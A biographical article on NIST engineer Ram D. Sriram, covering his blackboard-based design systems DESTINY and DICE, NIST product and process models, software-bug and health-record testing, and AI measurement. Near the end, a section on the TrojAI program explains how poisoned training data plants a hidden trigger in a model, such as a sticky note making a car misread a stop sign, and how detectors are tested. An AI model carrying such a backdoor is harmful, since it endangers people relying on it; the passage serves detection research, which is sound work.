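# Ram D. Sriram: a career from Carnegie Mellon and MIT to NIST's Software and Systems Division

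## Who is Ram D. Sriram, and what did he build at Carnegie Mellon and MIT?

Ram D. Sriram is an engineer and computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Since 2010 he has led its Software and Systems Division, which develops tests, reference data and standards for software. He began as a civil engineer, and his early research was on programs that help engineers design things together, especially programs that alert one engineer when another makes an important change.

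Sriram earned his first degree, in civil engineering, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 1980, followed by a master's and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, according to IIT Madras' alumni profile, *Ram Sriram*. He finished the doctorate in 1986 and joined MIT's engineering faculty the same year. He stayed at MIT until 1994, when he moved to NIST, according to NIST's staff biography, *Ram D. Sriram*. He first worked in NIST's manufacturing laboratory. His early papers appear under other forms of his name, with "D. Sriram" on the reports from the 1980s and "Duvvuru Sriram" on a 1993 magazine article.

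### Rules, blackboards and objects

A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that reasons from rules and facts drawn from human expertise. It typically has a knowledge base of rules, a context that holds what the program has established so far about the problem, and an inference mechanism that picks the next rule to apply. Such programs handle diagnosis more easily than design. Sriram, Logcher and Groleau (1987), in *An Object Oriented Programming Environment for Communication, Coordination and Control*, borrowed a distinction that explains why. In a "derivation" problem the solver chooses from a finite list of known outcomes, whereas in a "formation" problem the solver knows only how to put a solution together. Designing a building is close to pure formation, and it takes a team whose members each know little about how the others reach decisions.

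The blackboard architecture suits problems of this kind. Separate programs, called knowledge sources, solve a problem together by reading from and writing to a shared data store, the blackboard, without communicating directly. Each source has a condition and an action. When entries on the blackboard satisfy a source's condition, the system adds that source to an agenda. The system ranks the agenda and runs the top source, whose action writes a new entry that may satisfy the conditions of other sources. The blackboard has levels, from abstract to detailed, and a partial answer at one level can trigger work at another. Engineers often group several sources into a knowledge module. In Sriram's MIT work, a module could also be a person at a workstation.

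Object-oriented programming, the third ingredient, keeps data and the procedures that act on them together in objects. Sriram and his co-authors gave the example of BEAM-1, an object of the class "Beam" with a procedure for calculating its bending moment. Another part of the program can send BEAM-1 the message "calculate-moment" and get the result back, regardless of how the moment is calculated. A programmer can also attach a procedure that runs whenever a stored value changes, such as one that notifies everybody who relied on the old value. Much of what Sriram built at MIT depends on procedures of this kind.

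### DESTINY

Sriram turned to AI because of Steven Fenves, a professor of civil engineering at Carnegie Mellon. In a 2026 interview, *Building Trust in Software Systems*, Sriram recalled that Fenves proposed a doctorate on AI for engineering design and sent him to take computer science courses. One was a graduate course taught by Raj Reddy and Allen Newell. Reddy's group had built Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that became the model for many later blackboard systems. Around 1983, Sriram decided to try its blackboard architecture on structural analysis and design.

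The result, DESTINY, was the subject of his 1986 thesis. Sriram organized its blackboard as a hierarchy of abstraction, so that design could proceed from the general scheme of a structure down to its details, whereas Hearsay-II worked mostly from the bottom up, from sounds toward words and sentences. Links join entries at different levels of DESTINY's blackboard into one solution.

DESTINY has three kinds of knowledge module, according to the review of earlier systems in *DICE* (1989) by Sriram, Logcher and colleagues. A Strategy module controls the design process. Specialist modules carry out its tasks: ALL-RISE does the preliminary structural design, MASON analyzes the structure, DATON works out the details and CRITIC evaluates the design. Resource modules hold conventional numerical programs, such as finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to compute how it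 responds to loads. The four specialists follow the order in which a structural engineer works, but an engineer seldom goes straight through those steps. A component's real properties may differ from those first assumed, and the engineer then has to repeat the analysis. A blackboard suits this fairly well, since any module can react to a changed entry.

Accounts differ on how much of DESTINY existed as working software. Sriram said in the interview that he built the entire system in Schema Representation Language, an object-based extension of the programming language LISP. Bimal Kumar gave a narrower account when he reviewed the published thesis in *Book reviews*. The book's implementation chapter covers only ALL-RISE, which Kumar described as a small part of the DESTINY model and essentially an extension of HI-RISE, an earlier program for tall buildings by Mary Lou Maher of the same department.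 Kumar's account deserves more weight because he wrote within a few years of the work and had the thesis in front of him. It is also consistent with Sriram (1987), *ALL-RISE*, which covers that one module as a case study in design by constraints.

In the interview Sriram also called DESTINY "probably the first use of the Blackboard Architecture for engineering design". Papers from the time are consistent with this. When he and his MIT colleagues listed the successes of blackboard systems in 1987, they named speech recognition, signal processing and planning, but no design program. *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Structural Design* (Kumar, Chung and colleagues, 1987) described INDEX, a blackboard-based system for industrial buildings, but it appeared a year after the first paper on DESTINY. In his Edinburgh thesis, *Knowledge processing for structural design*, Kumar also used a blackboard for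 modules that choose, detail and review a structure, and he presented his overall model as an improvement on one by earlier researchers. The claim looks sound for structural engineering but is less certain for engineering as a whole, since a single blackboard program from before 1986 in another field, such as circuit layout, would disprove it.

Kumar called the thesis one of the pioneering works in its field. He added that more than five years later nobody was selling a system like DESTINY, and he asked readers not to judge the work by that.

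### DICE and the Hyatt Regency walkways

At MIT, Sriram helped set up the Intelligent Engineering Systems Laboratory in the civil engineering department. While there, he co-founded a journal on AI in engineering in 1986 and won a National Science Foundation award for young researchers in 1989. His main project was DICE, short for Distributed and Integrated environment for Computer-aided Engineering, which he began with Robert Logcher, a colleague who had worked with Fenves on early software for structural analysis. The US Army Research Office funded the first two years, from January 1987 to January 1989. The system was still named CIDCIS in the first year's report.

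Sriram and his colleagues were addressing poor coordination in American construction. Architects, structural engineers, and heating and ventilation designers usually work for separate firms and coordinate poorly, leaving the contractor to find conflicts between their designs. Work stops when a pipe runs into a beam, so designers leave generous extra space everywhere. At worst, people die, as when two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed on July 17, 1981, killing 114 people and injuring 186. Sriram and his colleagues built their 1989 report around that case.

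Three errors led to the collapse. The engineers' detailed design of the connection between the hanger rods and the beams was inadequate. The steel fabricator then changed the connection while preparing the shop drawings, the drawings used to make the parts. Finally, the engineers who checked those drawings missed the change.

A little statics shows why the change mattered. Call the load that one walkway puts on a hanger P. In the engineers' scheme one long rod ran from the roof through the upper walkway's beam and on down to the lower walkway. Each connection between beam and rod had to bear P, while the top stretch of the rod carried 2P. The fabricator replaced the long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the beam of the upper one. The upper connection now had to bear 2P. (Sriram and colleagues wrote that each of the fabricator's rods carries one walkway. The upper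 rod in fact still carries both, though this does not affect their point about the connection.)

With DICE, the conceptual designer would first post the preliminary design on the blackboard, including the loads and the reasons for the main decisions. The connection designer would then post the connection as an object, with the assumptions behind it. A truth maintenance system, a program that tracks what depends on each assumption, would check whether the new object violates any of the conceptual designer's assumptions. The connection object also contains procedures that identify which modules can modify it. The fabricator's module is one of them, so DICE would send the fabricator a message asking whether the connection can be fabricated on the building site. If the fabricator then posted a version with two rods, two parties would have altered the same object. DICE would look up the constraints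 that apply to both parties, test the two versions against them, and report any conflict to the designer and the fabricator.

For this to work, the blackboard has to record each object's creator, owner, creation time, version, justification and the other modules concerned with it, as well as its shape and size. Each value is marked as unknown, assumed or calculated. If an architect places a beam based on a guess about where the air ducts will go, the architect can mark the guess as assumed, and DICE can alert the right people when somebody replaces it with a real figure. The system also logs every request for information, which provides a record of who relied on what.

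Another obstacle was that different specialists describe the same thing differently, a problem that would occupy Sriram for much of his later career. In the 1989 report, the architect's module describes a beam by its length, width and position relative to the columns, while the ventilation engineer's module describes it by its two ends, its depth and a procedure for finding where a duct might pass through it. DICE therefore needs a translator between each module's description and the common one on the blackboard.

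### Settling a conflict

DICE has two ways to settle the clashes it finds. Sriram and colleagues took both from research on human bargaining, in particular Pruitt's 1981 book *Negotiation Behavior*.

DICE first tries to relax constraints. Every value on the blackboard comes with a range of acceptable values, and a constraint on it may be soft or hard. An architect may prefer certain beam proportions for their looks, while the structural engineer prefers others for strength. Both preferences are soft constraints. Suppose the architect will accept a width-to-depth ratio between 0.4 and 0.6 and the engineer one between 0.5 and 0.7. DICE can choose a ratio in the overlap, between 0.5 and 0.6, by itself and notify both of them. If the ranges do not overlap, the Strategy module prompts each side to widen its range. A hard constraint, such as a building code limit or a neighboring building, allows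 only a single value, so DICE cannot relax it.

In that case DICE turns to goals. Each participant has a hierarchy of goals, with the finished building at the top and particular loads on particular parts at the bottom. The system looks for the lowest level at which the parties can still agree and works out a new solution from there. For the walkways, Sriram and colleagues went up the hierarchy a step at a time:

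- At the lowest level the dispute concerns the loads on the connection and the rods. A coupler can join two short rods below the upper beam. The fabricator gets short rods, and the connection is back to bearing P.
- One level up, the parties can give up the idea of a shared connection altogether. Each walkway hangs from the roof on its own rod, and every connection bears P. The architect may dislike the look of the extra rods, which is a new conflict.
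- Higher still, they can do without the walkways, for example by putting in fast elevators, or redesign the building so that it needs no lobby.
- At the very top they may find that they have no common goal and do not want to construct the building. "Some negotiations are bound to end that way," the authors remarked.

The coupler is a good answer, and it shows the advantage of the second method over the first. Asking why the fabricator had wanted two rods resolved the dispute, whereas no compromise between P and 2P would have helped anybody.

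### What ran in 1989

Most of this was still a plan. In December 1987 the team completed a simulation of the Hyatt case, which ran on two Sun workstations. One machine held the blackboard and the modules for strategy, criticism and constraints, and the other held the connection designer and the fabricator. The designer's module posted the connection with one rod, the critic approved it, the fabricator's module retrieved it and posted a modified version, and the constraint module found the two incompatible. The strategy module then notified both parties, and the simulation ended before any negotiation. A theory of negotiation was still on the list of current work in March 1989, so the team's alternative rod designs illustrate a procedure it had yet to finish.

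The demonstration was also limited because the original connection was itself faulty. According to a footnote, the team knew this but assumed for the simulation that the connection was acceptable. DICE therefore caught the second of the three errors, but the team had set aside the first. The team also knew in advance which change to look for. On a real project, somebody would have had to write down beforehand that the upper connection must bear only one walkway, and the main difficulty is getting busy engineers to record such things.

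The team also had a set of utilities for defining objects, posting them to the blackboard and retrieving them. If a module requested a value that was not yet available, the blackboard forwarded the request to a module that could supply it. Another program, BUILDER, listed the construction tasks implied by an architectural drawing and produced a schedule with quantities and costs. BUILDER had first run as a single program, and the team was now splitting it into three modules that would communicate through the blackboard. The team had yet to develop a common communication protocol, add proper storage on disk and try the system in industry.

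### Later versions, and why locking failed

This account of DICE's later history comes mainly from Sriram's interview. Nicolas Groleau, a student, finished the LISP prototype in February 1989. It kept the whole blackboard in the computer's main memory, which limited how far it could grow. Sriram's group therefore wanted an object-oriented database, which stores objects on disk without breaking them up into tables. Two more students, Albert Wong and Shamim Ahmed, built a version on GemStone, a commercial database. As C++ spread through industry, the group rewrote its applications in that language and moved to ObjectStore, another commercial database.

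C++ was fast but awkward for this purpose. It did not let a programmer add new classes while a program was running, and it had no built-in way to reason from rules. Between 1989 and 1991 the students wrote COSMOS to add both capabilities. COSMOS could reason forward, from known facts to their consequences, and backward, from a goal to the facts that would establish it. Sriram tested it on the students in his expert systems course.

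Ordinary databases also caused problems for engineers because they protect data with locks. While one user's transaction is open, other users cannot change the records it involves, and sometimes cannot read them. A bank transaction takes a moment, but an engineer may work on a floor plan for days. If the database locks the plan all that time, colleagues must wait or work from old information, and they cannot see the unfinished work that they most need to comment on. Ahmed designed a different scheme for long, overlapping transactions and built a prototype. He also added a security mechanism that Sriram equates with what people now call role-based access, in which a user's permissions depend on the user's job.

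*The MIT Dice project* (Sriram and Logcher, 1993) describes the aims in nearly the same words used in 1987. DICE estimates the conditions where one discipline's work meets another's, records who used which data, and checks for conflicts. Sriram later worked at NIST to extend its product model, the structured description of the thing being designed.

In the 2026 interview, he said that DICE had all the features Facebook initially had, and better security. The 1989 system did share some features with a social network: people at different machines posted items to a shared store, and the software notified those with an interest in them. But its participants were modules in an engineering project, several of them programs, and it had nothing like the personal profiles and lists of friends around which Facebook grew. For security, the 1989 design recorded each object's owner and the modules that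 could modify it. Ahmed's mechanism came later. The comparison helps explain shared posting and notification to a modern reader, but I would not take it much further.

### The other DICE, and the books

A larger project, the DARPA Initiative in Concurrent Engineering, was also called DICE. It began in July 1988 with money from the Pentagon's research agency. Singh (1990), in *DARPA Initiative in Concurrent Engineering (DICE)*, listed ten participants in its first phase. They included General Electric, which managed the program, West Virginia University, which housed its research center, and Carnegie Mellon, but not MIT. The program aimed to let large organizations design a product and plan its manufacture at the same time, with demonstrations on aircraft engine parts and electronic assemblies. It also used a blackboard. Sriram and his colleagues called it "DICE2" to avoid confusion and noted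 that the two projects had much in common.

Sriram's thesis became a book, *Knowledge-Based Approaches for Structural Design*. It is dated 1987 in his own 1989 bibliography and 1990 in Kumar's review. He edited *Computer Aided Engineering: The Knowledge Frontier*, which the MIT laboratory issued in 1989, and, with Chris Tong, *Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Design* (1992). The fullest account of the MIT project is a book published by Sarven Publishers in 2002. NIST gives its title as *Distributed and Integrative Collaborative Engineering Design*, but Sriram called it *Distributed and Integrated Computer-Aided Engineering Design* in the interview.

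## Why did he move to NIST, and what did he do in its manufacturing laboratory?

In his 2026 interview, *Building Trust in Software Systems*, Sriram said he moved to NIST on the advice of Pradeep Khosla, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon. He gave no other reason there. In NIST's *Director's Corner Series with Ram D. Sriram*, he said he had planned to stay a couple of years and then move to another university. He was still at NIST twenty-five years later, which he put down to supportive supervisors, good colleagues, reasonable research money and time for his family.

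In the Manufacturing Engineering Laboratory he developed the engineering design program and led the Design and Process group. At MIT he had built tools for designers, but at NIST he worked on standards for passing data between tools that other people had built. His group studied data exchange between computer-aided design (CAD) programs, between CAD and the programs that analyze stress or heat, and between CAD and production planning, including 3D printing.

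### What gets lost between two programs

Suppose a designer draws a steel pin, 50 millimeters long and 5 across, to hold a hinge together, and specifies that its diameter may vary by at most a hundredth of a millimeter. The supplier uses a different CAD program and reads the file through a translator. The cylinder comes out right, but the tolerance may disappear or become text that is no longer linked to the diameter, and then somebody has to ask for it and re-enter it. The supplier never learns the pin's purpose, because the designer's program had no place to record it. An engineer who later substitutes a cheaper metal cannot learn from the file how much load the pin must carry.

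In his interview Sriram said that such failures cost the engineering industry several billion dollars a year. He named no study, but NIST had commissioned one, *Interoperability Cost Analysis of the U.S. Automotive Supply Chain* (Brunnermeier and Martin, 1999). The two economists, from the Research Triangle Institute, estimated that the failures cost American carmakers and their suppliers at least $1 billion a year. They interviewed ten companies: two of the three big American carmakers, five suppliers and three toolmakers. They first asked executives about each source of cost separately, which gave a total of $1.05 billion, 86% of it from dealing with problems after they had occurred, mostly by repairing or re-entering unusable files. They then asked for a single overall figure, which gave $1.02 billion.

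The close match shows that the executives were consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, and both totals include the same $90 million for delays to new models. Brunnermeier and Martin considered their estimate low because it left out small suppliers, marketing and repair, and the industry's own spending on solutions such as General Motors' translation center. A later study for NIST put the loss in American commercial, institutional and industrial buildings at $15.8 billion a year, and a NIST fact sheet gives more than $25 billion for manufacturing and construction together. "Several billion" is a reasonable figure for engineering as a whole, but it is not the result of the car study.

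One remedy is to write a translator for every pair of programs. Ten programs need 90 translators, counting each direction separately. With a neutral format, each program needs only one translator into the format and one out of it, or 20 in all. The main neutral format is STEP, the Standard for the Exchange of Product Model Data, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted as ISO 10303. NIST represented American interests in its development. STEP handled geometry well, and Sriram's group set out to record product information other than geometry.

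### The Design Repository

A design repository stores each part's shape, function and links to other parts, so that engineers can search old designs by what the parts do. In the interview, Sriram dated NIST's repository to 1995. *The NIST Design Repository Project* (Szykman and Sriram, 2002) dates its start to 1996, with a first version that summer. The 1996 date is probably more reliable, since Simon Szykman and Sriram wrote the paper while the project was still running.

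They described three prototypes. The first ran as a stand-alone program and demonstrated a language for design knowledge from an earlier project called CONGEN. The second worked over the web. Both kept their data in ObjectStore, the object-oriented database that Sriram's students had used for DICE. For the third, the team rewrote the software in Java and moved the data to Oracle 7, a relational database, which stores everything in tables.

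NIST used a relational database even though the underlying model consists of objects. In the interview Sriram mentioned only "pragmatic reasons" for this, but he and Szykman had explained them in 2002. Java had a standard way of communicating with relational databases from any vendor, and nothing comparable existed for object-oriented ones. Most companies already owned relational databases. If NIST had used an object-oriented one, companies might have concluded that they had to buy one too. The drawback was that some checks on the consistency of the data relied on features that not every relational database has.

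The team also kept nearly all the computing on the server, so that small firms with old machines would need only a web browser. But in April 2002, NIST's firewall still prevented anyone outside the agency from opening the system. The team tried the repository on two objects designed at NIST, including the set of sealed cases for the Declaration of Independence and the other US founding documents.

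Sriram said in the interview that the repository "revolutionized engineering design" and became a model for research on repositories. Some evidence supports the claim about research. Researchers at the University of Missouri-Rolla and the University of Texas at Austin worked with NIST on a shared vocabulary of engineering functions, which replaced NIST's own. *Assessing Design Repository Search Effectiveness*, a later paper by other researchers, refers to both the NIST project and a repository at Oregon State University. Showing that the repository revolutionized engineering design would require evidence from engineering firms. Szykman and Sriram had themselves presented the system as a pattern for future products, and they had no tool to promote.

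### Form, function and behavior

The repository was one of four NIST projects that needed a way to describe products. Fenves, Sriram's thesis adviser, came to NIST as a guest researcher and developed a common description, the Core Product Model. He wrote the first NIST report on it alone. Sriram wrote the revision, *CPM 2*, with Fenves, Foufou and three others (2004). In the interview, Sriram traced the model to DICE, while Fenves and colleagues traced it most directly to the Design Repository and noted what it shared with a European project called MOKA. The two accounts are compatible if, as Sriram says, the repository extended DICE's product model.

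The model treats any distinct thing in a product, from a screw to a whole gearbox, as an "artifact", and divides the information about it into three. For the hinge pin, with an invented load, the record would look like this:

- Function is what the pin is supposed to do, namely hold the hinge together under a load of 2,000 newtons.
- Form is the proposed solution. It has two parts, geometry (the cylinder) and material (steel).
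- Behavior is how a pin of that form performs. The record has slots for the program that calculates the stress, the result of the calculation, and a judgment of that result against the requirements.

Suppose an engineer then replaces the steel with a cheaper, soft aluminum alloy that fails in shear at 70 newtons per square millimeter. The pin's cross-section is about 19.6 square millimeters, so a load shearing it at one place would break it at roughly 1,400 newtons. The pin's form and calculated behavior have changed, but its function still requires it to carry 2,000 newtons. The engineer can see from the record that the new pin is too weak.

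Fenves and his colleagues kept the model general by leaving out anything specific to one industry. A pin, for example, is an artifact whose "type" is the word "Pin" and whose dimensions are in a line of text. That is enough for a sketch, but in a real product with thousands of parts, searching the text for each value would be slow. The team therefore proposed "model compilation", in which a program would read these descriptions and generate software classes from them, such as a Pin class with its own length and diameter.

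The Open Assembly Model adds a way to describe how parts fit together, which the Core Product Model mostly lacks. *Object-Oriented Representation of Electro-Mechanical Assemblies Using UML* (Rachuri, Han and colleagues, 2003) presented an early version. Its first author, Sudarsan Rachuri, was a guest researcher at NIST. *The Open Assembly Model for the Exchange of Assembly and Tolerance Information* (Baysal, Roy and colleagues, 2004) then applied the model to a gearbox. Sriram co-authored both papers.

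The assembly model represents a shaft in a bearing as a connection between two features, the cylinder of the shaft and the hole of the bearing. The connection may be fixed, movable or intermittent. The model also records which motions the joint allows and the tolerances on each feature, so an engineer can work out whether small errors in several parts will together make the shaft jam.

The gearbox came from a cordless drill and had to cut the motor's speed to a third. For this type of gear train, input speed divided by output speed equals 1 + N(ring)/N(sun), where the N's are the numbers of teeth on the outer ring gear and the central sun gear. A ratio of 3 therefore needs a ring with twice as many teeth as the sun. Baysal and colleagues entered the intended ratio under behavior and then a calculated one of 2.91, which they accepted. (They also listed an output torque of 6.99 newton-meters.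 With the stated input of 2.26, a ratio of 2.91 can give at most 6.58, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

The example also shows that, although the model's geometry comes from STEP data, people have to enter functions, behavior, tolerances and the reasons for decisions by hand, much as they had to with DICE.

### A language for processes

Factories also exchange descriptions of work, such as the order in which a shop drills, welds and paints a part. One scheduling program may treat "drill before paint" as meaning that drilling must finish before painting starts, while another may let the two overlap. The Process Specification Language (PSL) defines such terms in formal logic. Its basic concepts are activities, individual occurrences of those activities, the objects that take part, and points in time, and it builds more complex concepts from these. A software company can then translate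 its own terms into PSL's, and a computer can check what follows from them.

Sriram said that Craig Schlenoff and Michael Gruninger developed PSL under his leadership. *The Process Specification Language (PSL) Overview and Version 1.0 Specification* (2000) lists them first among its six authors and does not list Sriram, which suggests that he managed the work and they did it. Gruninger took the language to ISO, whose 2001 committee draft lists him as project leader. ISO published the overview, *Industrial automation systems and integration* (2004), as the first part of ISO 18629, and at least seven more parts followed in 2005 and 2006.

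### Did industry use them?

In the interview, Sriram said that the Core Product Model and its extensions had found widespread use at companies such as Boeing, General Motors and Ford, and had substantially reduced the cost of poor interoperability. The best evidence against this is *CPM* (Fenves, 2006), a talk by his own collaborator that lists Sriram among the contributors. NIST had built small pilots in Java and XML, but Fenves told his audience at Georgia Tech that no implementation model existed yet, and one of his closing questions was "is anyone interested in implementing it (NIST can't)?"

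Companies may have adopted the model after 2006, or used its ideas without its name, but no company statement or independent study has turned up to confirm either. The savings are also unconfirmed. The 1999 car study provided a baseline, but there is no sign that anybody repeated it to see whether costs had fallen. A 2007 award citation on a NIST staff page, *Congratulations to all!*, credits Sriram's leadership with "considerable reduction in interoperability costs" but gives no figure.

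He also pointed to two patents that cite the group's work as prior art. Such a citation shows that somebody thought the earlier work relevant, but the patented product doesn't necessarily use it. Prior art generally limits what an inventor can claim.

PSL is in a better position because experts from several countries had to agree on it before ISO could publish it, though that doesn't show that companies used it. Sriram named Siemens, SAP, Celestica and Rolls-Royce as users, but again there is no known confirmation from them. He also cited SysML and BPMN, two widely known notations for drawing systems and business processes. Conrad Bock led NIST's part in that work through the Object Management Group, an industry consortium.

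### From factories to hospitals

Sriram also managed a program on sustainable manufacturing, which grew out of the work on product models. A model that covers a part from design to disposal can include data on energy and waste as well as dimensions. In the winter of 2009–10, the team was working on a vocabulary to connect sustainability terms with the terms engineers use for a product's life cycle. Sriram credited Rachuri, Kevin Lyons and Mahesh Mani with leading the technical work.

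He said the program led to a new committee at ASTM, a private standards organization, and provided the scientific basis for two of its standards. One is E2986, a guide to evaluating the environmental aspects of manufacturing processes, whose 2015 edition appeared five years after he left the laboratory. He listed the other only as WK35705, an ASTM draft number.

In 2005 he started a program at the manufacturing laboratory called Manufacturing Metrology and Standards for the Healthcare Enterprise. He had noticed that hospitals and manufacturers have similar problems. A patient's record passes among doctors, laboratories, pharmacies and insurers much as a design passes among a carmaker's suppliers, and each recipient may keep it in a different form.

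In *Healthcare Strategic Focus Area* (Bock, Carnahan et al., 2005), Sriram and eight co-authors, including Fenves and Gruninger, argued that NIST should work on using computers to run health care efficiently. The National Institutes of Health looked for new treatments, they wrote, but no federal agency had a unit for this work. A speaker at a 2003 NIST workshop had said that only 5% of American family doctors used electronic medical records in daily practice. Health care costs also affected the car industry, adding $1,500 to the price of each General Motors car.

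The report concentrates on electronic records, medical vocabularies and ways of getting current research to doctors. For these Bock and colleagues proposed four components, most of them familiar from the group's manufacturing work:

- systems engineering, to settle what each piece of information means
- languages that express those meanings precisely
- model-driven architecture, the method behind the Core Product Model's "compilation", to turn one description into software for different systems
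- tests of whether systems follow the standards and can work together

Sriram later said that the report was the first to present a set of components for an interoperable framework. The report itself described the components as "an initial set" and did not claim to be the first. It laid out a plan and included no results from hospitals. Sriram kept working on the problem after he moved to NIST's computing laboratory.

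## What does the division he has led since 2010 do, and what has he said about measuring AI?

The division Sriram took over in 2010 belonged to the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), NIST's laboratory for computing. NIST's 2024 organization chart, *Information Technology Laboratory*, lists six divisions and 680 people, 86 of them in Sriram's division. Forty-one of the 86 were permanent or term staff, and most of the others were contractors and guest researchers.

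The division had four groups, according to NIST's *Division Organization*. One looked for software bugs, one analyzed scientific images and data, one tested health record systems, and one worked on cloud computing and networked devices. Each had its own manager, so Sriram mostly oversaw projects that other people ran. He also managed NIST's health IT program. The division's stated mission, to speed the adoption of "correct, reliable, testable software", predates his time as chief. NIST's *Software and Systems Division Organization* used the same words in 2008, when Mark Skall was chief.

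Congress sets some of the division's work. For example, a 2002 law requires NIST to help develop voluntary guidelines for voting systems, which most states use when choosing equipment. The division has to weigh each mandate against its own mission and expertise, according to a National Academies review, *Software and Systems Division* (2015). For digital forensics, the division keeps a library of over 1.5 billion file signatures that investigators can use to recognize known software on a seized computer. In scientific imaging, it built a tool that the National Institutes of Health uses to choose stem cells for treating macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. Another National Academies review, also titled *Software and Systems Division*, listed forensics, voting and imaging among the areas where the division had unique resources and skills.

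Sriram has probably left the post. He was still chief in the March 2026 interview *Building Trust in Software Systems*, but in November NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory Office Staff* listed him in the laboratory's head office. The division's old web address now leads to NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI. Its chief is Craig Schlenoff, who had worked on the Process Specification Language under Sriram. Schlenoff (2026) already used the new title in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a mid-year talk, so the change probably came in the spring or early summer.

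The reorganization also split up Sriram's staff. According to NIST's *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff*, many of the people who worked on images and AI now work under Schlenoff. NIST's *Software Security Group Staff* lists the specialists in software bugs.

### Software bugs

Sriram's division worked on two things needed to test static analyzers, which are tools that read a program's code without running it and warn of likely mistakes. One is an exact description of each kind of bug, and the other is a collection of programs whose bugs are already known.

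Irena Bojanova leads the Bugs Framework, a classification of software weaknesses. Each description has one cause, one operation and one consequence, plus attributes that give details. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014, shows why this is useful. A user could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back, and the server did not check the claimed length. In roughly the framework's terms, the cause was a missing check, the operation was verifying data, and the consequence was a wrong length. That wrong length caused a second weakness, in which the server read past the end of the message and sent back whatever lay next in memory, sometimes including passwords. Seeing both steps tells an engineer to fix the bug at the first one.

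The framework builds on the Common Weakness Enumeration, an older catalog whose entries overlap and leave gaps. Sriram said in the interview that the framework can describe any possible software weakness in any programming language. He cited no test of this claim, and a single weakness that the framework can't describe would disprove it.

The Software Assurance Reference Dataset, led by Vadim Okun, is the collection of flawed programs. It has over 170,000 programs in C, C++, Java, C#, PHP and other languages. Many come with a matching version that lacks the bug, according to NIST's Director's Corner post. An analyzer that flagged every program would catch every flawed one, so testers need the clean versions to see that its warnings are worthless.

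Some of the programs were production software in which people later identified weaknesses. Others are artificial, written for tests by hand or by a program. The tester knows exactly what is wrong with an artificial program, but it may be much simpler than real software. Nobody can be sure of having found all the bugs in production software, so it is hard to say how many an analyzer missed. The dataset therefore also includes real programs into which people have inserted known flaws.

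The division tests analyzers through its Static Analysis Tool Exposition, in which toolmakers run them on programs that NIST supplies and send back the output. NIST researchers then study whether the warnings are correct and matter for security, and how well each tool ranks them. The exposition has no winner because its purpose is to help toolmakers improve. Not having a winner probably makes companies more willing to expose their tools' mistakes, but it makes the exposition less useful to customers choosing a tool.

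### Health records

Sriram said in the interview that most health care data is exchanged in a format called HL7 version 2, and that NIST is the principal author of the method for writing its testable requirements.

A clinic that gives a child the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine can report it to the state's immunization registry in an HL7 v2 message, which consists of lines of text divided into fields by vertical bars. The line about the vaccine begins with RXA, and its fifth field holds the vaccine's code, in this case 03. The general standard leaves many fields optional, so two systems can both follow it and still fail to exchange what they need. Health agencies therefore write a narrower specification for immunization reports that defines which fields a sender must fill in, how often a field may repeat and which codes it may contain.

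Robert Snelick led work on a NIST platform where agencies can write such a specification in a form that a computer can process, and then produce a test tool from it. A test of the clinic's software would go like this:

1. The tester enters an invented child and an invented vaccination into the software.
2. The software produces a message for the registry.
3. The test tool checks the message against the specification. It looks for the RXA line, checks that the fifth field has something in it, and looks up the code in the permitted list.
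4. The tool compares the message with the invented case. If the code is 08, the message is well formed but reports a hepatitis B vaccine, which the child never had.
5. The tester gets a list of errors and where they occur. The software passes if it has made none.

Such a test can detect when a program garbles what a nurse typed, but not whether the nurse typed the right thing.

The federal health department uses NIST's tools when it certifies electronic record systems. Certification mattered a great deal to vendors under the Meaningful Use program, because Medicare and Medicaid paid doctors and hospitals to use certified systems. The American Immunization Registry Association also tests registries with NIST's tools every quarter. Sriram said that the registries had improved dramatically, and that the adoption and performance of electronic records had "increased dramatically" since Meaningful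 Use began. He gave no figures for either. Regular testing could plausibly explain the registries' improvement, since it shows their staff exactly what to fix. The federal payments are the more obvious explanation for the adoption of electronic records.

### The stop sign and the sticky note

The best example of the division testing AI is TrojAI, a program to detect hidden behavior that an attacker has planted in an AI model. In the interview, Sriram used traffic signs to explain the problem. A model for a self-driving car learns from labeled pictures to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker who can tamper with the training adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled as speed limit signs. After that, anybody can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

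Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the model can correctly identify every sign in 10,000 test pictures if none contains a yellow square. Testers would have to guess the trigger before they could include it, and it might as easily have been a blue dot or a strip of tape. TrojAI therefore aims to develop techniques for inspecting the model itself.

The program belongs to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST runs a public competition for it in which teams try to detect trojans in neural networks, according to NIST's *Applied AI Research Group*. Sriram named Walid Keyrouz, Timothy Blattner and Michael Majurski as the key staff. To compare detectors, the organizers need some models they know are poisoned and some they know are clean, for much the same reason that the bug dataset includes clean versions of flawed programs. A detector that misses a poisoned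 model leaves the car dangerous, and users would soon ignore one that flags clean models. Sriram explained why people would want such detectors but gave no detection rates to show how well they work.

### Measuring AI, and measuring with it

Sriram uses the term "AI metrology" for the measurement of AI systems. In the interview he called for standardized methods of assessing their accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness. Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, since a tester can count how often a model is right on examples with known answers. But the poisoned traffic sign model could score perfectly on such a test and still be unsafe to put in a car. Trustworthiness is harder to define and measure, and Sriram did not say how he would do either.

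His description of the field also conflates measuring AI, as in TrojAI, with using AI to measure something else. Much of the division's work with AI was of the second kind. For instance, Joe Chalfoun and Adele Peskin use AI to sharpen images from weak MRI scanners so that they match those from scanners with a magnetic field almost fifty times stronger. If this works, small clinics could get good images from cheaper machines. But it wouldn't show how to measure an AI model, and it makes such measurement more urgent, since a doctor has to know whether the AI has added a detail that was not in the patient.

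In a post for NIST's Director's Corner from about 2020, Sriram promised a focus on AI tools for metrology, including "testing algorithms and developing standard datasets". He repeated those words in the 2026 interview, followed by the same sentence about "several machine and deep learning metrology projects". Both times, he described this as future work.

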